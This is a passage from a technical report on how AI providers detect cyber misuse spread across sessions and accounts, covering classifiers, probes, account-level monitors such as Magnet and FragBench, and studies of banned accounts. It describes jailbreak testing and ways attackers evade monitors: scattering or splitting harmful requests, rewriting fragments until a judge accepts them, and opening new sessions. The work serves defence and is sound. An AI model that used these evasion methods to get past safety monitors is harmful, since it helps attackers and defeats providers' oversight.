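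Anthropic's billing rules suggest that cyber requests are especially hard to judge. Anthropic charges for certain requests that its classifiers block before Claude answers, but only in the categories where the classifiers' false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. Those categories include biology but not cybersecurity.

### What a policy contributes

A usage policy gives a provider grounds to look for misuse and act on it, but does not itself detect misuse. Anthropic states in its policy that its Safeguards Team monitors for violations. Google keeps Gemini API prompts, their context and the model's answers for 55 days to detect breaches of its policy, and limits the use of these logs to enforcement.

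The policy also lets a provider close an account for breaking the rules before anyone has proved a crime, even if the provider doesn't know the user's real name or whether an attack succeeded. Nimmo (2025) reported that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks for policy violations since February 2024, including influence operations and scams as well as cyber activity. When OpenAI finds a violation, it bans the accounts and, where appropriate, shares what it learned with partners.

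Anthropic's ban on coordinating malicious activity across accounts may be the most useful rule against split operations. If Anthropic can show that ten accounts belong to one attack, it has grounds to close all ten, including those whose requests look harmless.

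## Classifiers that judge one request or one conversation

Providers handle too many conversations for people to read, so misuse classifiers do the first check against the usage policy. The provider sets a threshold for each classifier's scores, and a score above it can stop the answer, trigger a closer check or count against the account.

### What a classifier reads

An input classifier scores a request before the model answers it. An output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which used one of each. The developers generated artificial training examples from a list of forbidden and permitted content categories, so they could cover a new threat by revising the list.

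Neither classifier processed the whole exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some attackers scattered a harmful question through a longer, harmless text, and others got answers that looked harmless without the question. The paper replaces both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. It scores the request first, then rescores the exchange as the model produces each batch of tokens (words or pieces of words).

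A scattered question is like a split operation on a smaller scale. An exchange classifier may catch it because all the pieces are in the same text.

### Probes and cascades

Running a second language model over every exchange is expensive. A probe is a much cheaper classifier that uses the model's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In its simplest form, a probe calculates

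score = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations at one token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed x, so the probe adds almost no work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a mid-sized open model, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Only a company that runs the model has its activations, however, so a coding-tool vendor that buys access through an API can't use a probe.

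A cascade combines the two by having the probe check every exchange and send suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. A false alarm from the probe only triggers a second check, so the provider can set the probe's threshold low.

Anthropic's version uses a probe on the main model as the first stage and a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, as the second. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ran this cascade on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which scores traffic without blocking it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full cascade flagged 0.05% of traffic.

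They also paid testers to attack four successive designs. The testers looked for jailbreaks, ways to get past a model's safeguards, and asked eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table shows the number of jailbreaks that drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| Design | Serious jailbreaks found | Computing cost, first design = 100 | Share of real traffic refused |
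|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The counts are too small to rank the last three designs, but together they let through 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the first design's rate. The reduction in computation is much clearer.

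Since nearly all traffic is harmless, a refusal rate of 0.05% means the false positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%. But this result is for weapons questions, which few users ask. Harmful cyber requests are harder to separate from harmless ones because they resemble security work and everyday programming.

### Error rates on cyber requests

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured this difficulty at Google DeepMind. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared the probes with language models prompted to do the same. The table shows two of those models and the probe the researchers selected for further tests.

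| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security requests flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 19.7% | 13.1% | 11.5% |
| Attack requests missed | 8.6% | 16.0% | 8.6% |
| Attack conversations missed | 13.5% | 20.9% | 26.3% |
| Reworded attack requests missed | 20.7% | 33.9% | 42.5% |

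The probe flagged harmless security requests almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. Cybersecurity experts had chosen the security requests because they superficially resembled attacks, so the probe would probably flag a security professional's normal work less often. Some of the test sets were also small. The error rates for harmless conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the set contained only 61 conversations.

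The gap is partly due to how Kramár and colleagues chose to weight errors when they set the probes' thresholds. They gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack a weight of 5 and a false alarm on harmless security work a weight of 2. A provider with millions of ordinary users has good reason to choose such weights, but they put much of the burden of false alarms on security researchers, who are already complaining about it.

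Google's cascade works a little differently from Anthropic's. It has two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the request passes.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the request without a second check.
- If the score falls between them, a language model decides.

When the probe passed about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either classifier alone. The researchers report that such a cascade can outperform Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes against cyber misuse in Gemini.

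### What OpenAI and Anthropic deploy

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), two tiers of classifiers scan the messages in every conversation with the company's most capable public model. The first tier quickly checks only whether the text concerns cybersecurity or biology. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about safety rules, assigns the answer to a risk category, if any applies, and blocks high-risk answers. For users without special approval, the blocked categories include using agents to search for software flaws on a large scale and developing exploits that chain several flaws together.

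For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that monitors activations while the model writes. If it detects a dangerous pattern, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check, then blocks the answer or lets it continue.

These classifiers back up the model's own refusals. With the classifiers off, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of adversarial cyber prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI had generated the prompts with programs designed to defeat earlier models. OpenAI tested the classifiers on a deliberately difficult mix of borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigations and artificial examples. It reports that the second-tier model performed about as well as it did with GPT-5.5. Such a test can show whether a new version is worse than the last, but it doesn't measure the false positive rate on ordinary traffic.

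Anthropic uses a probe followed by a trained language model for Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026. It trained the cyber classifiers on forbidden exchanges and on attacks that its automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because these could enable widespread abuse.

The classifiers also have to decide which dual-use work to allow. Anthropic lets Opus 5 look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which users usually receive it. Attackers often lack the source code, so the type of file is a rough clue to the user's purpose, though Anthropic acknowledges that there are innocent reasons to examine a compiled program.

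Anthropic reports that the Opus 5 classifiers catch nearly as many harmful requests as those for Claude Fable 5 while blocking much less defensive work. thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the release, that safety classifiers triggered on 5% of a benchmark called FrontierBench, down from 42%. OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered on it. The earlier 42% rate suggests that the previous rules were blocking much legitimate work.

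To test the safeguards, Anthropic gave an attacking model up to 400 calls to reach a plainly malicious goal, such as encrypting a victim's files. The attacker learned when a classifier had blocked it and could go back and try again, but it rarely succeeded. One outside company completed a single task in about 100 hours of testing, with prompts that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on many other tasks. Two other companies completed none. This is good evidence that the classifiers resist openly harmful requests, but an attacker who splits up an operation may never need to make one.

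### False alarms among ten million sessions

Some of the classifiers above have a false positive rate lower than the 1% assumed in the earlier invented example, so this second invented example assumes 0.1%. A provider handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 1,000 belong to attacks, and its classifier has a recall of 45%.

- True alarms: 1,000 × 0.45 = 450
- False alarms: 9,999,000 × 0.001 = 9,999
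- Precision: 450 / (450 + 9,999) = 4.3%

About 4% of the alarms are correct. At five minutes each, a day's alarms would take about 870 hours to review.

Better recall would help less than one might expect. A classifier that caught every attack at the same false positive rate would have a precision of only 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% while keeping recall at 45% would raise precision to 31%. The following formula shows why:

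odds that an alarm is right = (recall / false positive rate) × (attack sessions / harmless sessions)

In the example, the first ratio is 450 and the second is 1 in 9,999, so there are about 22 false alarms for every real one. Recall can't exceed 100%, but the false positive rate can in principle keep falling.

A precision of 4% may be good enough to justify a second check or a switch to a weaker model, but it would be a poor basis for closing accounts.

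The example treats each session separately, but an operation with many sessions gives the classifier more chances to raise an alarm. If an operation used five sessions, each with an independent 45% chance of raising an alarm, 95% of such operations would raise at least one. Someone would still have to find that alarm among thousands of false ones, and 45% is probably far too high for sessions that contain only harmless-looking fragments.

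### Why fragments defeat an accurate classifier

Even a classifier that never misjudged whether a text broke the usage policy would miss most of a split operation. Attackers and honest users can send the same words, as in the server scan example, and a classifier that reads only the text must give identical texts the same score.

If 20 attackers and 20,000 honest users send the same request, no classifier threshold can separate the two groups. Flagging the request catches all 20 attackers, but only 0.1% of the alarms are right, and passing it catches nobody. In the formula, recall and the false positive rate are equal, so an alarm doesn't change the odds that a user is an attacker. More training data or a larger classifier wouldn't help, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell the groups apart.

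In its threat model for Astra, OpenAI warns that users can combine "individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful workflow.

Fragments of a real attack are rarely identical to honest requests. They may mention an unusual combination of subjects or ask for odd details, so their text can contain weak evidence of the attack. Experiments are needed to measure how much evidence it contains.

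### Measuring detection on fragments

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a new test because existing ones had two faults. Many contained tasks that a weak, freely available model could already do. An attacker gains nothing from using a provider's stronger model on such a task, so these tests can't show whether dividing the task helps. Other tests contained questions that models answered despite their safeguards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a well-known set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. An attacker has no reason to divide a question that the model will answer directly, and a detector has no forbidden request to find.

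The new test therefore needed questions that weak models got wrong, guarded models refused and strong models could answer if they were willing. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more harmful, which produced 4,800 candidates. They then applied three filters:

1. Several strong models that seldom refuse had to agree on the answer. This left 4,042 questions.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to refuse the question. This left 1,227.
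3. Weak models had to answer wrongly in at least four of five attempts. This left 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity.

The main results come from the 50 biology questions. The researchers measured uplift, the share of questions an attacker answered correctly with a guarded model's help minus the share a weak model answered correctly alone. When they asked GPT-5 the questions directly, it got 1.3% right, mostly because it refused. When they divided the questions into harmless-looking parts and had a weak model combine the answers, the score rose to 45.3%. The best of four jailbreak methods reached 18.7%. Dividing the questions helped much less with models that seldom refused. The questions were multiple choice, so a weak model could guess some of them, and 45.3% therefore overstates how much of the material the attacker would have learned.

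Brown and colleagues then divided both the refused questions and ordinary WMDP questions into parts, and tested whether a classifier could tell which set each part came from. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Classifier | AUC on jailbreak prompts | AUC on fragments |
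|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, an open safety classifier | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| The same classifier after training on examples of these attacks | 0.89 | 0.76 |

The fragments contained some evidence, and training helped the classifier use it. But the training examples came from the same attack method as the test, an advantage a provider facing a new attacker wouldn't have.

An AUC of 0.76 is also much less useful to a provider than it sounds. If the scores of harmful and harmless items followed bell curves of equal width, a classifier with this AUC would catch about 2% of harmful items at a false positive rate of 0.1%. In the example with ten million sessions, it would raise roughly 20 true alarms and 10,000 false ones. The real curves may have different shapes, but providers need very low false positive rates, and a classifier this weak catches few attacks at those rates.

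The researchers also tried judging users instead of single prompts. Each simulated user had sent between 10 and 400 queries. The system kept up to 30 of the most suspicious ones and gave them to a language model together. The AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model. A simpler method that kept only the most recent queries failed when a user sent many harmless ones, because they pushed out the earlier evidence.

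Combining queries recovers some of what single-prompt classifiers miss, especially with a more capable model. Still, false positives rose significantly for every classifier when harmful queries made up only a small share of a user's traffic. The experiment also assumed that the provider could trace all the queries to one user. The results apply more to biology than to cyberattacks, because honest programmers produce far more material that resembles fragments of an attack.

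### Monitors that read a whole conversation

A conversation is the easiest group of queries to judge together, because its text is already in one place. A monitor that reads the whole conversation can use an early message to interpret a later one. For example, a user might say that a server belongs to someone else, then ask twenty messages later for a way into "it". The later request is ambiguous on its own, but the earlier message makes clear that the server is someone else's.

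Kramár and colleagues included this kind of case in their Gemini tests, using artificial conversations that began with harmless or ambiguous security questions and became openly malicious over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5% of these conversations and the selected probe missed 26.3%, as the earlier table shows. Each missed only 8.6% of single attack requests. Because the conversations eventually became malicious, a monitor could catch some of them from the last few messages alone. The results therefore don't show how well a monitor would detect a conversation in which every message stayed harmless.

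Long conversations, which are common with coding tools, also make attacks harder to detect. The researchers hid attack requests in prompts padded with entire code repositories. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole text missed 99.1% of them, because one harmful passage barely changes the average of a long text. The selected probe averages scores over ten-token windows and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the attack requests and flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts of similar length. This method is good at finding one harmful passage in a large amount of code, but it can detect an attack split across several individually harmless passages only if the model's activations reflect the connection between them.

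Longer text also gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. Flash flagged almost one in five harmless security conversations, compared with one in seven harmless single requests. Researchers generated these conversations to mimic attacks, so the rate on real traffic should be lower, but an honest tester's long session could still contain many of the same signs as an attacker's.

When a new session begins, a monitor that reads only the current context loses the earlier evidence, and so does the model. This may be partly why Isak and Dressman's divided tasks succeeded more often in separate sessions than in one conversation. Opening a new session isn't suspicious, since honest users do it whenever they change subjects.

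A monitor can also fail to connect requests within what the user would consider one conversation. For Astra, OpenAI runs a separate monitor that looks for agents acting outside their users' instructions. Some API requests reach it without a lasting conversation identifier. The monitor still checks each of these requests, but it can't join them into a complete record or automatically pause the conversation. A misuse monitor that relied on the same identifiers would have the same problem.

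In the six-step operation, a conversation-level monitor could help Provider B if the attacker wrote the tool and looked up the target's systems in one coding session, because it would examine steps 2 and 3 together. It would help Provider A much less, because the research in step 1 and the copied files in step 6 would be in separate sessions, which the monitor would judge separately even if they came from the same account.

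## Combining the sessions of one account

If the attacker in the six-step operation uses one account with Provider A, stateful monitoring could connect steps 1 and 6. But rereading a user's whole history after every new session would take a lot of computation, so researchers have tried to reduce each session to a small record that preserves the evidence.

### Magnet's checklist

Isak and Dressman, who measured how often divided tasks succeed, propose a detector called Magnet in the same paper. It tracks what the model has delivered to an account and ignores what the user claims to want. It works in four steps:

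1. Experts choose the attacks to look for and list the capabilities that each one requires. A capability is something the model can produce that could form part of an attack, such as a piece of working code.
2. For each session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and marks every capability on the list with a 1 if the outputs contain it and a 0 if they don't.
3. Magnet merges these marks with the account's earlier ones by a logical OR, which gives a 1 if either mark is a 1.
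4. Magnet flags the account when the merged list contains a chosen fraction of the components of any attack.

Suppose an attack has five components, A to E, and the provider flags accounts that have at least four of them.

| Session | A | B | C | D | E | Merged list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A (1 of 5) |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A (1 of 5) |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A, C (2 of 5) |
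| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A, C, D (3 of 5) |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A, C, D, E (4 of 5) |

Magnet flags the account after session 5, although no session contained more than two components. The unrelated work in session 2 had no effect, and the second A in session 3 wasn't counted. With a threshold of three, Magnet would have flagged the account one session earlier, but it would also have flagged more of the honest accounts.

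Magnet doesn't read the user's reasons, so neither a cover story nor a true explanation can lower the count. A penetration tester who builds the same five components under contract therefore ends up with the same list as an attacker.

The merged list is also small and contains no conversation text, so a provider could in principle keep it after deleting the conversations. This would help when five weeks pass between two steps. A reviewer who received the flag would then know which components the account had obtained but couldn't check the original text.

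### The test on 336 scenarios

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on a balanced set of 336 scenarios. The harmless ones apparently came from WildChat-1M, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and from failed attack attempts. One of the other detectors judged each session separately. The second searched all of a user's sessions for the 20 messages that most resembled descriptions of attacks, then had a language model judge them together. All three detectors used the same language model.

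The paper ranks the detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The published percentages fit 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios exactly. The counts below, and Magnet's precision, follow from them by arithmetic.

| Detector | Attacks flagged | Harmless scenarios flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
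|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 75 | 3 | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 121 | 7 | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 126 | 6 | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

The detector that judged each session on its own was usually right when it flagged something, but it missed more than half of the attacks. Both detectors that used the account's history found far more. Magnet found only five more attacks than the message search, so the results support using history much more strongly than they support Magnet's way of storing it.

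Magnet had a clearer advantage in another experiment. Isak and Dressman repeated the messages of one session up to 25 times, so that copies could take places among the 20 from other evidence. The message search's recall fell from 59% to 43%, though it had reached 71% at 15 copies. Magnet's recall fell from 73% to 66%. Copies can't change the result of a logical OR, so this drop probably reflects inconsistency in the model that marks the sessions.

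The precision figures depend on the balanced test set. Magnet flagged 6 of 168 harmless scenarios, a false positive rate of 3.6%. If a provider had a million accounts, 100 of them belonging to attackers, Magnet would produce 75 correct flags and about 35,700 false ones at the same error rates, a precision of 0.2%. Six errors are too few to estimate the rate accurately, and failed attacks are harder to recognise as harmless than most customers' conversations. Even so, the false positive rate would have to be far lower before a provider could act on Magnet's flags alone.

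Old accounts are also a problem because the merged list only grows. Suppose an honest programmer has a 1% chance of producing each of the five components in any session, and the chances are independent. The probability that the account has at least four components is about 0.04% after 10 sessions and about 40% after 100. A provider could let marks expire after some months, but it would then miss attackers who work slowly. Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions to attacks and found little change in F1, so harmless work doesn't hide the components. But they didn't study honest programmers who collect components over many sessions.

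The test covers two harm domains, phishing and a homemade incendiary device. Magnet detects only attacks whose components experts have listed in advance. Isak and Dressman compare it to signature-based detection, which recognises known threats. They assume the attacker uses one user ID and doesn't adapt to the detector. They leave open how to handle an attacker with several accounts, a problem that *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) addresses.

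If Magnet's list for the six-step operation had one component per step, the account at Provider A could show at most two of the six components. A threshold low enough to flag the account would also flag many auditors and journalists.

### FragBench's graph of tool use

A detector can also learn from examples what attacks look like, so it doesn't need an expert's list. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) provides such examples, based on 24 campaigns that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had described publicly. A language model divided each campaign into 4 to 16 fragments, and an agent then ran the fragments in a closed test environment with 24 connectors and imitation targets. For six of the campaigns, nobody has confirmed that the attackers used AI, so those examples are based on guesses about how they might have used it.

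The detector turns a user's activity into a graph, a set of points with links between them. Each point is a tool-use event, either a tool call or its result. Two events get a link for any of five reasons:

- One is the result of the other.
- One directly follows the other in a session.
- They belong to the same session.
- They mention the same file, web address, hostname or IP address.
- Their inputs are nearly identical.

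Only the last two reasons can link different sessions. For example, if a tool call on Monday saves a file with an unusual name and a call on Thursday opens it, the filename links the two sessions. A very common file counts for much less, because it would otherwise link unrelated work.

The software then groups linked events into chains, and a trained classifier gives each event a probability of belonging to an attack. A chain's score is the highest probability among its events. The classifiers use a summary of the linked events and features such as the tool's name, the size of the input or result, and whether the call succeeded, but not the text of the events.

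Mehta and colleagues trained seven classifiers on 70% of the material and tested them on the rest. The four designed for graphs had F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.96, and the three conventional ones had scores of 0.88 to 0.91. All seven received the summary of linked events, so comparing them doesn't show how much the links between sessions helped.

The scores are much lower for single campaigns. When the researchers tested the best classifier on one campaign's events together with all the harmless test events, F1 ranged from 0.06 to 0.81. The lowest score came from a campaign with so few events that false alarms greatly outnumbered correct ones. The classifier's accuracy in that test was still 94.7%, which implies a false positive rate of about 5% per event, since nearly all the events were harmless. If such errors were independent, a harmless chain of 30 events would have a 79% chance of containing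 at least one. Real errors probably cluster, but the rate for whole chains is unknown because the researchers reported results only for single events.

#### How the harmless data affects the results

The attack events came from tools that actually ran, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented the harmless events, including their tool results and error messages, because running thousands of harmless tasks would have cost too much. A classifier could therefore score well by distinguishing real tool output from invented output, without learning anything about attacks.

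This risk is serious because the classifiers rely on sizes, tool choices and failures, which a language model may not imitate accurately. Mehta and colleagues found an example in their first version, where each harmless session stood alone and the classifiers could separate the two sets almost trivially. They then generated chains of related harmless sessions and matched the sizes of inputs and results, but left a full check for remaining differences to future work.

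The fragments of each attack are also unusually easy to link, because the researchers usually had one fragment save its results in a file that the next one opened. A real attacker may keep the results outside the model's view, where they leave no shared filename. The test set also contains every campaign, so the classifiers had probably been trained on other versions of each one. The results therefore don't show how well the method would detect a campaign that was absent from its training data.

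#### Why the single-prompt judge did so badly

FragBench also includes a judge, a language model that reads one prompt at a time and decides whether to allow it. The judge performs close to chance on the finished attacks because the researchers rewrote fragments until it accepted them. About 60% of fragments passed before the rewriting and nearly all passed afterwards.

The judge's poor result confirms that a determined attacker could defeat this kind of check, but it doesn't measure how often fragments of real attacks pass it. Comparing the judge with the graph classifiers is unfair to the judge, because the researchers adapted the attacks only to the judge and trained only the classifiers on this material. A fairer test would use attacks adapted to both and harmless sessions from real users.

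### Early and late flags

A detector's F1 score is the same whether it flags an attack at the start or after the theft. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) score timing separately in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They mark a harm window in each conversation, from the agent's first harmful commitment until the agent carries out the goal, and check whether a monitor's first flag falls inside that window.

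On requests split within a single conversation, the monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95. They separated harmful conversations from harmless ones well, but a monitor can reach that score even if it flags attacks too late. The problem is greater for a whole account, where the harm window may last for weeks. Neither Magnet's test nor FragBench's reports how much of an attack remained when it was flagged.

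### What 832 banned accounts did

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's threat intelligence team had found them. The researchers chose these accounts from a larger number of bans because there was enough detail about them to match their activity to ATT&CK. They summarised each account's activity and extracted 13,873 observations of 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

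| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% |
| Weakening defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between machines in a network | 6.5% |

The median account used 16 techniques. This is encouraging for account-level monitoring, because one account often contains much more evidence than a single fragment. But the researchers chose accounts with plenty of detail, so the median for all attackers is probably lower.

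Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The best marker of a risky actor was lateral movement (moving from one compromised machine to others). The 54 accounts that used it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Stealing stored passwords, using remote access and packaging collected data were also three to five times as common among the highest-risk actors.

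Part of this result comes from the scoring method, which gives lateral movement and password theft some of the heaviest weights. An account that used them would tend to score higher even if it were otherwise similar to the others. The finding still makes practical sense, because these activities usually require access to somebody's network, while a person can write malware without ever using it.

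Several traditional clues to an actor's risk were weak. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, so each accounted for only 7% to 8% of the variation. Accounts limited to the chat interface, the API or coding tools had similar risk profiles. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk actors used more than 30. GTG-1002 differed in having software that let an agent carry out many stages in sequence with little human help.

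The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. If a provider adds classifiers for activity inside networks, it will ban more accounts for that activity even if attackers' behaviour stays the same.

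The sample includes only accounts that were caught, so it may not represent all attackers. Malware development may be common in the sample because many attackers do it, or because it is easier to recognise than other activities. Few accounts were used to move through networks, but other attackers may have done this with other companies' models or without being noticed. Without missed attackers or honest accounts in the sample, the analysis can't estimate recall or how many penetration testers would match the same profile.

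### Signals in an account's behaviour

An account's pattern of use can reveal things that no single conversation contains, such as how fast the account is working. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), GTG-1002's activity peaked at thousands of requests, with several operations per second over a sustained period, which is faster than a person typing into a chat page can work. The model also received far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was sorting stolen information. Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. But speed mainly identifies automation, and honest customers also run large groups of agents that read a lot and write little.

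Working hours can suggest where an operator is. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described activity between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., with none at weekends and an apparent break on a Chinese holiday. OpenAI (2025) also noticed that a group of accounts working on surveillance tools kept mainland Chinese business hours. Because millions of office workers keep the same hours, this signal does little to help investigators find an operation, though it is useful for working out who is behind one they have already found.

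Repeated targets are a more specific signal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group that saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions, and used them to resume its work in later sessions. Such notes partly undo the effect of splitting an operation, because the attacker has to tell the agent in each new session what earlier sessions found. If the notes pass through the model, the provider may see the same list of organisations in session after session. An honest consultant's client list can produce the same pattern, but a consultant's notes are less likely to contain other people's passwords.

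Tool sets and instruction files can also persist across sessions. GTG-1002 connected standard penetration-testing tools to Claude through MCP, and several later groups used publicly available attack frameworks or software derived from them. Anthropic also found that operators of propaganda campaigns reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Finding the same tools in two sessions is weak evidence of an attack because professional testers use them too. Finding the same distinctive instruction file in both is better evidence that the same people wrote the inputs.

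Refusals can add another signal. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes monitoring for repeated variants of a refused request and for sudden shifts from harmless questions to running code or reading sensitive data. It doesn't measure how well these checks work. Honest users also rephrase refused requests, especially when a classifier has blocked legitimate security work.

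Several weak signals can be useful together. Suppose 1 account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker. Suppose also that machine speed is 10 times as common among attackers as among honest users, a set of penetration-testing tools 20 times, and repeated work on the same outside organisation 50 times. If the signals were independent among both groups, the odds for an account with all three would be

1/100,000 × 10 × 20 × 50 = 1/10

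or a probability of about 9%. That would justify a review but not a ban. In practice, the signals overlap, because anyone who gives an agent testing tools will probably also work at machine speed and spend weeks on one client. Multiplying the numbers therefore overstates the evidence.

All these signals are harder to interpret when an attacker uses a stolen API key, because the account then contains two people's work. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys and mixed the campaign's requests with those of the keys' owners. A Magnet list would merge the owner's components with the attacker's, and suspending the account would interrupt an innocent company's service. A sudden change in tools, hours or targets may then be the best clue, if the owner's normal use is regular enough for the change to stand out.

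### Clio and privacy-preserving summaries

The methods above look for behaviour that somebody has already defined or supplied as an example. To discover new kinds of use, a provider needs an overview of its traffic, preferably one that doesn't require employees to read private conversations. Anthropic built Clio for this purpose. *Clio* (2024) and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, describe its main stages:

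1. A language model extracts attributes from each conversation, such as the topic or the requested task, and leaves out details that identify people. Software records others directly, such as the number of turns.
2. Another model converts a description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering program groups conversations whose embeddings are close together.
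3. A language model writes a summary of each group. Clio arranges the groups in levels, so an analyst can go from a broad category to a specific task.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy from 1, for direct identifiers such as names, to 5, for general details only.

Clio also removes groups that contain few conversations or few users. The cut-off might be 50 conversations, for example.

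An analyst could use this overview to notice that many people have started asking for an unfamiliar kind of tool, which might lead to a new classifier or a new entry in Magnet's list. It is much less useful for finding one split operation. Clio groups conversations by topic, so the research on the target, the tool-writing and the sorting of files would probably end up in three groups among thousands of honest conversations. If the work was unusual enough to form its own group, that group might be too small to keep.

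These limits follow from the privacy protections. Removing names and small groups protects a patient who describes a rare illness, but it also removes a victim's name that might have linked two sessions. To combine one account's sessions, a provider has to keep some information about that account, whether as marks, links or text.

### Human investigators

Account-level monitors mostly help a provider choose which accounts people should examine. To help tell an attacker from an honest security tester, an investigator can check facts that the conversations leave out, such as whether the customer is a registered security firm, whether an internet address appeared in an earlier attack, or whether a supposed client has actually suffered a breach.

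The first lead may come from people outside the AI provider. Anthropic found one propaganda operation after a tip from a group that tracks the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner. The group's reporting also independently confirmed who was involved. Monitoring model traffic alone cannot provide this kind of evidence.

Investigators also use AI. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic's team relied heavily on Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data the investigation produced. The team still needed ten days to map the full extent of the operation, and it banned further accounts as it identified them.

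## Finding one operation spread over many accounts

Magnet and the other account-level monitors work only if the provider knows which sessions belong together. If the attacker in the six-step operation researches the target from one account and sorts the copied files from another, Provider A has two short histories with little evidence in either. The provider has to link the accounts through account records, which identity checks can improve, or through the content of the sessions. Researchers have tried several ways of using the content, and one group has proved a limit on how well any of them can work.

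### How the clustering monitor works

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* describes a monitor that groups similar requests from all of a provider's users. It works online, which means that it judges each request as it arrives, while the provider can still refuse it. For each request, it takes six steps:

1. A standard monitor, a language model that reads only the current session, gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
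2. Another model turns the session's text into an embedding, the kind of number list that Clio uses to compare meanings.
3. The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. The cluster stores the request with its score. It drops duplicates and ranks the rest by suspicion.
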